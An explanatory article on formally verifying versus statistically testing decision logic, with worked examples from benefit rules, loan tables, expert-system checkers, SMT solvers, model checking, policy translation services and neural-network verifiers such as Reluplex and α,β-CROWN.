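# Formal validation of AI decision logic compared with statistical testing

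## What does it mean to verify, validate or test a decision system?

A decision system takes in information about a case and returns a decision, such as to pay a sum of money, refuse a loan or apply a brake. Its decision logic is the mapping from inputs to decisions. Programmers can write this mapping as rules, or a training procedure can fit it to examples. A fitted mapping consists of weights, the numbers inside a model such as a neural network. There are two main ways to check a decision system. In formal validation, people state what the system must do over a defined set of conditions, and a tool proves that it does or finds a case where it doesn't. In statistical testing, people run the system on samples and estimate how often it fails.

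An invented housing benefit will serve as the rule-based example. A household with a monthly income of up to 1,200 euros receives 400 euros. Above 1,200 the office takes off 50 cents for every further euro, and above 1,500 it pays nothing. With x for the income and f(x) for the award, the decision logic fits in three lines:

- f(x) = 400 if x ≤ 1,200
- f(x) = 400 − (x − 1,200)/2 if 1,200 < x ≤ 1,500
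- f(x) = 0 if x > 1,500

The learned example is a network in a car that receives a camera picture and the current speed and returns "brake" or "do not brake". Its decision logic came from training, which adjusted a very large set of weights until the outputs matched recorded examples. Nobody wrote that logic, and it contains no explicit rule about pedestrians.

### The terms

A property is a precise statement about a system's inputs and outputs that is either true or false. Suppose the law that created the housing benefit also guarantees that any household earning at least 1,200 euros will have at least 1,600 in total. The corresponding property is that if x ≥ 1,200, then x + f(x) ≥ 1,600. The three rules violate this property, because a household earning 1,501 euros receives no benefit and so has only 1,501 in total. That income is a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.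 There are 99 counterexamples, from 1,501 to 1,599.

The specification is the full set of properties and assumptions against which people check a system. Here it would include the assumption that incomes are whole euros between 0 and 5,000. Verification is checking that the system satisfies its specification. Validation is checking that the specification and the system are right for the operational context, meaning the people, environment, data sources, laws and uses surrounding the system's decisions. Formal validation, as a name for the whole procedure, covers both, since someone has to choose the statement before a tool can prove it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC make much the same distinction in a draft technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), in which developers verify a system against its specifications and validate it against the stated or implied needs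 of users and organisations. That draft went back to its committee in October 2025, and a second one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), had followed by February 2026, so the wording may still change.

The difference between the two jobs matters because a proof only shows that a system conforms to a specification. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne describes writing a function that finds the element before x in a list, or returns the last element if x comes first. He then wrote a property for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The property was wrong. For the list a, r, x, r, the function correctly returns r, but the property then requires x to be the first element. Wayne noticed only when he was checking his article for errors. Dafny rejected the code because the code and the property disagreed.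 If he had made the same mistake in both, Dafny could have accepted the code.

For a car, much of the operational context goes into the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which its makers intend the system to work, such as daylight, on motorways, at up to 100 kilometres an hour. An ODD is written in prose, but a prover needs a mathematical set of inputs, and how well such a set represents the ODD is a large, separate question.

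Provers differ in soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proven. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. ISO/IEC define soundness the same way and completeness nearly the same way, although their draft also describes soundness as identifying all valid behaviours, which sounds more like completeness and is better ignored. If a verifier is unsound, its report that a property is proven is worth little. Incompleteness is less serious, but it can produce false warnings. After Wayne fixed a real error in his function, Dafny reported an access to an empty list that could not occur. It had failed to infer that a list in which the function had just found x could not be empty. He argues from this that testing is more robust in everyday work, since a little testing may find a true bug while a little proving often yields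 only a warning that people ignore. This objection is weaker when a verifier returns concrete counterexamples, which he grants Dafny sometimes does.

Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Official usage separates verification, validation and testing less sharply than the definitions here do. ISO and IEC cover testing in a separate document, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) treats all three together in a framework for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation". *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) counts 16 "verification methods" for bias, ranging in rigour from simple metrics to monitoring in production, so the word "verified" in a product document does not necessarily mean that anything was proved.

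### Three forms of claim

A check of a decision system produces one of three kinds of statement. The housing benefit example is small enough to illustrate all three with the same rules.

A universal claim is that the property P holds of x and f(x) for every input x in a domain D, written ∀x ∈ D: P(x, f(x)). For the benefit, D is the set of whole-euro incomes from 0 to 5,000, and the claim is false. For the braking network, an engineer might let D be all slightly darker or lighter versions of one picture of a pedestrian on the road, with "the network returns *brake*" as the property. This D is tiny compared with the ODD, and a proof over it covers only the pictures in D.

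A statistical claim concerns frequency. If inputs turn up according to a probability distribution Q, the probability that P fails is at most p, and the tester attaches a level of confidence:

Pr[P(x, f(x)) fails, with x drawn from Q] ≤ p, with confidence 95%

The confidence level describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If a tester repeated the whole exercise many times, at most 5% of the resulting bounds would be wrong. In the benefit example, if every income from 0 to 5,000 euros is equally likely, the true failure rate is 99 in 5,001, or about 2%, so a claim of "at most 3%" is true. If half of all applicants earn between 1,501 and 1,599 euros, the failure rate is 50%. The rules and the property are the same in both cases and only the distribution Q has changed, so a failure rate means very little unless Q is stated.

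A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The claim it yields is that the system passed k of n tasks. If a clerk tests the benefit rules at every multiple of 100 from 0 to 5,000, the rules score 51 out of 51, even though they break a legal promise to people at the 99 income levels between 1,500 and 1,600.

### What would refute each claim

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that falsifiability separates the statements of empirical science from others: "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience." In his example, "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no observation could refute it. A claim about a decision system is falsifiable if the person who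 makes it specifies in advance which observation would refute it. For instance, "the benefit system is fair" is not falsifiable until someone specifies a result that would count as unfair.

Popper's criterion rests on an asymmetry between proving and refuting universal claims. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim by deduction. Likewise, if every income in D satisfied the property, an income of 1,501 would satisfy it. It does not, so the universal claim is false. Popper also held that a law is more informative the more it rules out, which gives a rough way to compare specifications. A property that covers a wider D, or demands more of the output, can be wrong in more ways and is worth more if no counterexample is found.

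Popper saw that people can always avoid a refutation, for instance by changing a definition after the fact. An engineer who finds the counterexample at 1,501 and then removes the incomes from 1,501 to 1,599 from D does this. In his chapter *Falsifiability*, Popper allows such changes but insists on treating the result as a new system and examining it afresh. In the benefit case, the new claim would be true but would not cover the 99 income levels removed from D.

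Engineers can verify decision logic, although Popper also maintained that experience can never verify a theory. His argument was about inferring laws of nature from observations, and decision logic differs in two ways. First, its domain may be finite. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) sets out his distinction between strictly universal statements, which range over an open class such as all swans anywhere at any time, and numerically universal ones, which cover a finite list and are strictly speaking singular. "Every whole-euro income from 0 to 5,000" is such a list, so every case can be checked. Second, the decision logic is itself a text or a formula that is fully available to the checker. A deduction from the formula can cover infinitely many inputs, as a theorem about triangles covers all triangles. Whether the machine on the road computes f and whether its inputs stay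 inside D remain empirical questions.

A single failure does not refute a statistical claim. Suppose a supplier claims a failure rate of at most 1% under Q. One failure in 1,000 runs is consistent with this claim, which allows about ten. Even 1,000 failures in 1,000 runs would not logically contradict it, because the probability of that result would be tiny but not zero. Refuting the claim therefore requires a pattern of failures and a rule fixed beforehand, such as treating more than 20 failures in 1,000 random draws as refutation. A system that met the 1% limit would exceed 20 failures in fewer than one in 500 such tests.

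Popper wrote in *Falsifiability* that a few stray observations will hardly lead scientists to drop a theory, and that they wait for an effect others can reproduce. An error in software with fixed logic is reproducible, because anyone can enter 1,501 and get the same wrong answer. A model that picks its outputs partly at random may not repeat its error, and a universal claim about such a model has to cover every possible outcome of the random choice.

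The benchmark score is the safest of the three claims but the least informative, because it covers only the tasks in the set. Only rerunning those tasks can refute it. Applying the score to other tasks requires separate evidence that it generalises. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed questions and "generalised accuracy" for accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. It adds that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

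### Dijkstra's remark and its exceptions

Computer science has its own version of the asymmetry. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." People mostly quote the line alone, but in the original it is a corollary to an argument about a piece of hardware.

Dijkstra's university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and he calculated that trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but users need every one to be right because nobody knows which ones they will ask for. As long as the circuit remains a black box, it can be checked only by what he called "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes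 of critical cases. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

The remark does not hold when the domain is small enough to test in full. The housing benefit has only 5,001 possible inputs, which a computer can run in an instant, and if every one had passed, the test would have been a proof. Faster hardware also makes larger domains testable. At a billion multiplications a second, the test that Dijkstra estimated at 10,000 years would take about seven months, or five hours on a thousand such machines. Better hardware would still not make it possible to test the braking network in full. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^1,800,000 different values. That equals 2^14,400,000, compared with 2^54 for the multiplier.

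Wayne points to another exception, in which tests complete a proof. If someone can show that a whole class of inputs will pass if one particular input does, testing that input is enough. In the benefit rules, total income rises steadily from 1,200 to 1,500 euros and again from 1,501 upwards, so the total is lowest at the start of each range. Two tests, at 1,200 and 1,501, therefore cover all incomes, but the tester had to read the rules to know that.

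### Knowledge in rules and knowledge in weights

Embedded knowledge is the set of assumptions about the subject that are built into the decision logic. When the rules are written out, an official can read these assumptions and check them against the statute. The line containing the figure 1,500, for example, amounts to a statement about which households need no help. Verifying embedded knowledge means comparing each rule with its legal source and checking that the rules together have the properties they should. The rules can pass the first check and fail the second. Each of the three lines might copy its clause of the law faithfully, yet a household on 1,501 euros would still receive less than another clause promises.

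Nothing in a neural network's weights can be compared with a statute. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If you double the bias and all the incoming weights of any ReLU unit inside the network, and halve all its outgoing weights, every decision of the network stays the same. Because a weight can be changed this freely, as long as the numbers next to it change to match, its value does not represent a fact about pedestrians.

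The mapping as a whole can still have properties. For example, the braking network could be reduced to a single unit that takes the speed v in metres per second and the distance d to an obstacle in metres, computes z = 2v − d + 5, and brakes when z is above zero. The property to prove is that the car brakes whenever the obstacle is two seconds away or closer (d ≤ 2v). A counterexample would need both d ≤ 2v and z ≤ 0. But if d ≤ 2v, then 2v − d is at least zero and z is at least 5, so no counterexample exists at any speed or distance. The numbers 2, −1 and 5 serve only as coefficients in this proof, and 20, −10 and 50 would give the same decisions. ISO/IEC describe the same set-up for full-sized networks, where a solver tries to simultaneously satisfy a condition on the inputs, the arithmetic of the network, and the negation of the condition on the outputs.

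When knowledge is embedded in a network's weights, verifying it means proving that, over D, the network behaves as if someone had written that knowledge into it. This is narrower than reading a rule, because a network that always brakes also satisfies the two-second property. To exclude such a network, someone has to think of a further property, that the car does not brake on a clear road, and specify it too.

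## How can written decision rules be checked for every possible case?

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, which engineers write down as if-then rules. In the early 1980s, researchers at Stanford University built one called ONCOCIN to advise physicians whose patients were receiving experimental cancer treatments. One of its rules sets the dose for the first treatment cycle after an aborted cycle at 75% of the previous dose, if the patient's blood counts are good enough.

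In the early 1980s, developers mostly checked expert systems by running them on test cases. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that examined the rules of the expert system ONCOCIN without running them on any patient. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, reports that this program is generally believed to have been the first verification tool for such systems.

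### The standard faults in a set of rules

The program gathered all the rules that set the same value in the same situation, such as the dose of cytoxan within one drug combination. It then listed every combination of the conditions in those rules. The cytoxan rules had three yes-or-no conditions: whether the blood counts allowed a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. These make eight combinations, and the program looked up which rules applied to each.

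Four of the eight combinations had a problem. Two had no rule, and a third had two rules that gave the same dose. The fourth covered patients with poor blood counts in a later cycle, just after radiation. Rule 69 lowered their dose because of the blood counts, but rule 600 did not.

Suwa and colleagues call these faults missing rules, redundancy and conflict. They add subsumption, where two rules give the same result but one has extra conditions. Later tools also checked for circular rules. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes one of these tools, a Lockheed program called CHECK. In a simple example from Preece, anyone with a degree is a graduate, and any graduate has a degree. A program that tries to establish either fact through the other may loop forever.

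Checkers can look for these faults without a written specification, because the faults are suspicious in almost any set of rules. However, some of the reports are harmless. ONCOCIN's checker assumed that every combination needs a rule, so it sometimes proposed rules for combinations that made no medical sense, and an expert had to reject them. A person also has to specify which conclusions conflict, except when one directly negates the other. EVA, another Lockheed tool, could detect unaided that rules concluded both "male" and "not male", but a person had to declare that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible.

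When Boeing analysed seven of its working expert systems with one of these tools, KB-Reducer, it found a variety of errors. But the checks could be slow. Preece mentions a set of 570 rules that took KB-Reducer ten hours. In the worst case, the tool has to consider 3^n combinations for n facts, because each fact may be true, false or left out. For 25 facts, that is about 847 billion combinations. KB-Reducer's developer expected the worst case to be rare, because no one writes rules that distinguish so many cases.

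### A loan table with a gap and a conflict

The same faults can appear in a table of four rules. In this invented example, a lender knows an applicant's income in thousands of euros (0 to 200), the percentage of income spent on debt payments (0 to 100), and whether the applicant has ever defaulted. "Refer" means a loan officer decides.

| Rule | Income | Debt ratio | Prior default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
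| 1 | at least 40 | at most 35 | no | approve |
| 2 | any | any | yes | refuse |
| 3 | any | above 40 | any | refuse |
| 4 | below 40 | at most 45 | no | refer |

With whole numbers, there are 201 × 101 × 2 = 40,602 possible cases. No rule covers an applicant with an income of at least 40, a ratio from 36 to 40 and no default. This leaves 805 cases without a decision (161 incomes × 5 ratios). An applicant with an income below 40, a ratio from 41 to 45 and no default gets both "refuse" from rule 3 and "refer" from rule 4. There are 40 × 5 = 200 such cases.

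Rules 2 and 3 also overlap in the 12,060 cases with a default and a ratio above 40. Suwa and colleagues would call this overlap redundancy, since both rules apply and both lead to refusal. Preece calls a rule redundant only if removing it changes no conclusion, and neither rule meets that definition. Without rule 2, for instance, a defaulter with a ratio of 20 would get no decision.

A tester who drew 100 of the 40,602 cases at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the 200 with the conflict. She could run all 40,602 instead, as with the housing benefit. But if the lender recorded income in cents and added twenty yes-or-no questions, running every case at a million a second would take about 134 years.

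### Searching all the cases with a solver

A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for values that make every condition in a set of logical conditions true at once. If it finds such values, it returns them with the result "satisfiable". If it proves that none exist, it returns "unsatisfiable". Basic solvers, known as SAT solvers, handle only true-or-false variables. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle numbers, so they suit the loan table.

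To prove a property, an engineer gives the solver the rules and asks it to find a case in which the property is false. Let i be the income, r the debt ratio and d the statement that the applicant has defaulted. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The conditions of the four rules are:

- c1: i ≥ 40 ∧ r ≤ 35 ∧ ¬d
- c2: d
- c3: r > 40
- c4: i < 40 ∧ r ≤ 45 ∧ ¬d

The property that every applicant gets a decision means that at least one of the four conditions always holds. To check it, the engineer enters the permitted ranges of i and r together with the property's negation, ¬c1 ∧ ¬c2 ∧ ¬c3 ∧ ¬c4, which states that all four conditions fail.

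For all four conditions to fail, the applicant must not have defaulted (c2) and r must be at most 40 (c3). Given both of these facts, c4 can fail only if i is at least 40, and c1 can then fail only if r is above 35. This leaves incomes of at least 40 with ratios from 36 to 40, so the solver returns "satisfiable" and one such case as a counterexample, perhaps an income of 40 and a ratio of 36. To look for the conflict, the engineer enters c3 ∧ c4, and the solver may return an income of 0 with a ratio of 41.

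Here every step followed from the one before. In harder problems, a solver has to guess a value, work out the consequences and go back if it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers then add a condition that excludes the combination of values that caused the contradiction, which may rule out billions of cases at once. But no known method is fast on every problem, and a solver that runs out of time leaves the question unanswered.

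The solver does not choose the repair. For the 200 conflicting cases, the lender could let "refer" win. An applicant with an income of 39 and a ratio of 42 would then see a loan officer, while one with an income of 40 and the same ratio would get a refusal. If the lender doesn't want higher earnings to count against anyone, "refuse" has to win, so rule 4 should stop at a ratio of 40. The 805 uncovered cases need a new rule, and the lender could reasonably approve or refer them. Suppose it refers them:

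- Rule 4, repaired: income below 40, ratio at most 40, no default: refer
- Rule 5, new: income at least 40, ratio from 36 to 40, no default: refer

The table now approves 5,796 cases, refers 2,445 and refuses 32,361, for a total of 40,602. When the engineer repeats the search for an applicant without a decision, the same reasoning leads to incomes of at least 40 and ratios from 36 to 40. Rule 5 covers exactly those cases, so requiring that rule 5 also not apply produces a contradiction. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that every applicant gets a decision. A similar search finds no applicant for whom two rules give different decisions, so every applicant gets exactly one decision.

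The solver can also return "unsatisfiable" because of a mistake in the constraints. If the engineer mistypes the permitted incomes as "at least 200 and at most 20", no income meets both limits, so the solver will find no counterexample to any property. The engineer can catch this error by running the solver once without the negated property and checking that it finds at least one permitted case.

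### Comparing two applicants

The lender wants a higher income never to hurt an applicant. This is an example of monotonicity, which means that when one input rises and the others stay the same, the output never moves in the wrong direction. Checking this property requires comparing two applications, so the engineer gives the solver two copies of the rules. The copies have the same ratio and default record, but one has income i and the other has income j, with j ≥ i. If refuse counts as 0, refer as 1 and approve as 2, the negated property is that the decision for j has a lower number than the decision for i.

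In the version where "refer" wins the conflict, the solver can return the incomes 39 and 40 with a ratio of 42 as a counterexample. It finds no counterexample in the repaired table. For the applicant with income j to do worse than the applicant with income i, the applicant with i must get at least a referral, so there is no default and the ratio is at most 40. Rules 2 and 3 therefore don't refuse the applicant with j, so the applicant with i must be approved and the applicant with j referred. But approval requires i ≥ 40 and a ratio of at most 35, and since j is at least as large as i, rule 1 approves the applicant with j as well. This argument covers all 4,060,200 pairs of different incomes.

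### Rules that depend on earlier decisions

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Suppose a bank offers a credit line on which customers start owing nothing. They may draw €10,000 whenever they owe less than €50,000, and may repay €10,000 whenever they owe at least €10,000. The property to check is that no customer ever owes more than €50,000.

In bounded model checking, the engineer creates a variable for the debt at each step, b0, b1, b2 and so on, up to a chosen limit. She then gives the solver the constraints that b0 is zero, that each later debt follows from the previous one by a draw or a repayment, and that at least one debt exceeds 50. With a limit of twelve steps, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the debt cannot exceed 50 within the first twelve steps, but does not show whether it can at the thirteenth.

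The step limit can affect whether the solver finds a violation. Suppose the bank may also charge an account fee of 1 at any step. With a limit of five steps, the solver still finds no violation. With a limit of six, it finds that a fee followed by five draws causes one, as the debt rises to 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 and then 51.

Induction can remove the limit on the number of steps. The engineer shows that the property holds at the start, and that any step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. For the original credit line without the fee, she asks the solver for a debt of at most 50 that one step takes above 50. It returns 45, which a draw would raise to 55. This is a false alarm, because a customer whose debt starts at zero and changes in tens can never owe 45. She then proves a stronger property, that the debt is a multiple of ten and at most 50. Under this property,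 a customer who owes less than 50 owes at most 40, so a draw raises the debt to at most 50 and the solver finds no counterexample. The proof holds for any number of steps, but it relied on someone noticing that the debt is always a multiple of ten.

If a system has few enough states, like the credit line with its six, a tool called a model checker can visit all of them. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe how model checkers search every reachable state and return the path to any violation. The main obstacle, they explain, is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified model instead of the complete code, and the simplification may remove the detail that causes the fault.

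NASA's Remote Agent, a control program, froze when it first took charge of the Deep Space One probe, after a year of extensive testing. Two of its processes were waiting for each other because of an unlikely order of events that had never occurred during testing. Ordinary tests cover only the orderings that happen to arise, so engineers also use model checkers, which try every ordering their model allows.

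### Policies written in ordinary language

Many organisations have their rules only in a document, not in a table or program. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates such documents into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. A language model splits the policy into passages and turns them into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. Experts can then inspect the rules in structured English, correct them and try them on test questions.

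When the chatbot gives an answer, several language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. A solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three translations must agree, or the service reports that the text is ambiguous. The solver then checks C against the rules. It returns "valid" if C follows from the rules and P, "invalid" if C contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if C could be true or false. A solver can establish "valid" with the method from the loan table, by searching for a case where the rules and P hold but C does not, and finding none.

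In one example, a park charges seniors $35.75 in the low season, and a chatbot tells a visitor with $35.40 that this isn't enough. The solver found a counterexample, because the policy also lets visitors pay part of the fee with discounted credits. Using credits reduces the senior discount, but with 15 credits the total is $35.34, which the visitor can afford. Two Claude language models had accepted the chatbot's answer as valid.

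Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report that the method "exceeds 99% soundness". This figure is a measured frequency, unlike the soundness of a verifier. It equals 100% minus the percentage of all decisions in which the service wrongly returned "valid", so a service that never returned "valid" would score 100%.

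An and colleagues tested their version on 1,131 statements that follow from a policy and 558 that do not. For comparison, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the statements without a solver.

| Method | Correct statements approved (of 1,131) | Other statements wrongly approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
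| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 92.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

At its strictest setting, the service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which is where the 99.4% soundness figure comes from. It also failed to approve 85% of the correct statements. When it returned "valid", it was wrong about once in 18 times, and its lead over the language model on that measure is small enough to be due to chance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but only 42.4% of all verdicts on this test set were right. Unlike a language model's opinion, the service provides a set of rules and a counterexample that a person can examine.

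The wrong approvals almost certainly come from the translation. If the solver works correctly, a false "valid" means that a language model mistranslated the policy or the statement, or that the test set has a wrong label. The translated policy can also lack a variable it needs. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid".

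Missing vocabulary was also the main obstacle when *NeuroSTAR* (2026) tried to translate driving law into logic. Its system compares several candidate translations and uses their differences to correct them. Before testing it, the researchers removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets, but these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on texts as ambiguous as those removed.

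AWS has added tools for repairing translations of written rules into formal policies. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (AWS, 2026) describes one that works out how to change a formal policy so that it passes the customer's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions that cause ambiguity. A policy that passes its tests may still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover, so an expert still has to compare the rules with the document. Some policies are also poorly suited to formalization. In *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025), Cook, who works for AWS and has an interest in the method, recommends it for questions such as eligibility for medical leave but would distrust a formal definition of a good poem.

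### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Language models can also write specifications and proofs for ordinary software. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported such a project with Theorem, a program verification firm. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, relays the results from another outlet, Interesting Engineering. Anthropic's model Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library, in 123 open-source libraries.

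Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a function many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that the function will not crash on any input that meets certain conditions, then wrote a proof. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning in them.

The work uncovered errors that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Another was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic stressed that the verified software may still contain errors. Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in it, and the work so far applies only to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment.

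Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, raise a more general objection. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of analysis, and were responding to a different project, in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude to describe one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The work led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that a checked proof only shows that a theorem follows from a particular model and particular assumptions. The model may not match the code, and the theorem may not express what the programmers wanted. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses AI agents to translate programs for a verifier, similarly concedes that without formal guarantees for all the translations, its result is not an end-to-end proof about the original program.

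In one example, from a study called FaithformBench, a translation made a false statement provable. The researchers gave an AI translator the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem. The mistyped income range in the loan example caused the same problem.

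The objection about models is weaker against the proofs for the 123 libraries. These proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on Claude's description of what the source code does, although they do depend on the simulated environment. The objection about intentions still applies, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash and would satisfy the specification.

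Proving that software does everything it should takes a much fuller specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, whose developers proved that it behaves exactly as specified for every input. The specification took years of expert work. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several companies now hope to use AI to cut such projects to hours or days. But someone still has to define how the software should behave first.

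## How can a trained model be checked mathematically?

A neural network is a formula, so a program can search it for counterexamples even though it has no written rules to enter into a solver. Checking the single unit that decided when to brake took only a few lines of algebra. Larger networks need algorithms, most of which rely on the simple shape of the ReLU function.

### A network as a set of linear pieces

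A ReLU unit is active when the sum it receives is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. When the state of every unit is fixed, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so its output is a linear function of its inputs. The network as a whole is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. A network with n ReLU units has 2^n combinations of states, although many may match no possible input.

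A query to a verifier consists of a condition P on the inputs, usually a range for each one, and a condition Q on the outputs, which usually compares them with each other or with fixed numbers. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write the question as whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x, where f is the model. As with the loan table, the verifier searches for a counterexample.

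A network with two ReLU units is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the property to check is that its output y is at least 0.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

### Bounds and case splits

The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU turns these into [0, 2] for h1 and [0, 1] for h2, so y lies in [−1, 2]. This range is correct, but it does not prove that y is at least 0. It includes −1 because the method bounds h1 and h2 separately, although both depend on the same input. For y to equal −1, h1 must be 0, which happens only at (0, 0), and h2 must be 1, which happens only at (1, 0).

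Cutting the input square into smaller squares raises the lower bound on y, but never to 0, because y is 0 along the edge where x2 = 0. With squares of width w, the worst lower bound is −w, so a million squares would prove only that y is at least −0.001.

Linear bound propagation also records how each unit depends on the inputs. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative here, so h1 equals x1 + x2. For h2, let z = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h2 ≤ (z + 1)/2. Substituting this into y gives

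y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + 3·x2 − 1)/2

The right-hand side is smallest at (0, 0), where it equals −0.5. This bound is twice as good as the interval bound, but it is still not a proof.

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The only unit whose state is undecided is h2, which depends on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.
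- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2.

Neither expression can be negative, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. In a larger network, the verifier computes new bounds after each split, drops every case that the bounds settle, and splits the rest again. The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It runs the bound calculations on graphics processors and tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step in whichever direction improves them. It took first place in the field's annual contest in 2026, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

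### Exact solving

Exact solvers put the whole network and the negated property into one set of constraints. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided unit gets an extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1. For h2, the constraints are:

- h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ z
- h2 ≤ b and h2 ≤ z + 1 − b

The constraints force h2 to equal z when b = 1 and to equal 0 when b = 0. A solver typically starts by letting b take any value from 0 to 1, because problems without whole-number variables are much easier to solve. The constraints then allow h2 to be anything up to (z + 1)/2, the same line as before, and y could again be as low as −0.5. The solver therefore has to try b = 0 and b = 1 separately, which repeats the case split above.

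Another option is to enter each ReLU into an SMT solver as an either-or statement. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the solver may then have to consider every combination of active and inactive units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities. The algorithm lets variables go outside their limits and ReLU units have the wrong output while it repairs these violations one at a time.

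Suppose an engineer uses Reluplex to look for an input to the two-unit network that makes y at least 1.95. All variables start at zero. The algorithm raises y to 1.95, which requires h1 to be 1.95 too. The sum entering h1 is still zero, so the algorithm raises that sum to 1.95. It can do this by setting x2 to 1.95, but x2 may not exceed 1, so it then lowers x2 to 1 and raises x1 to 0.95. Now z is −0.05, h2 is correctly 0, and every constraint holds. The algorithm has found the input (0.95, 1) without splitting any unit into cases. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times.

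| Method | Result for "y is at least 0" | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≥ −1, no verdict | yes | no |
| Linear bound propagation | y ≥ −0.5, no verdict | yes | no |
| Branch and bound on ReLU states | proof | yes | yes, if it can split every unit and solve the linear cases exactly |
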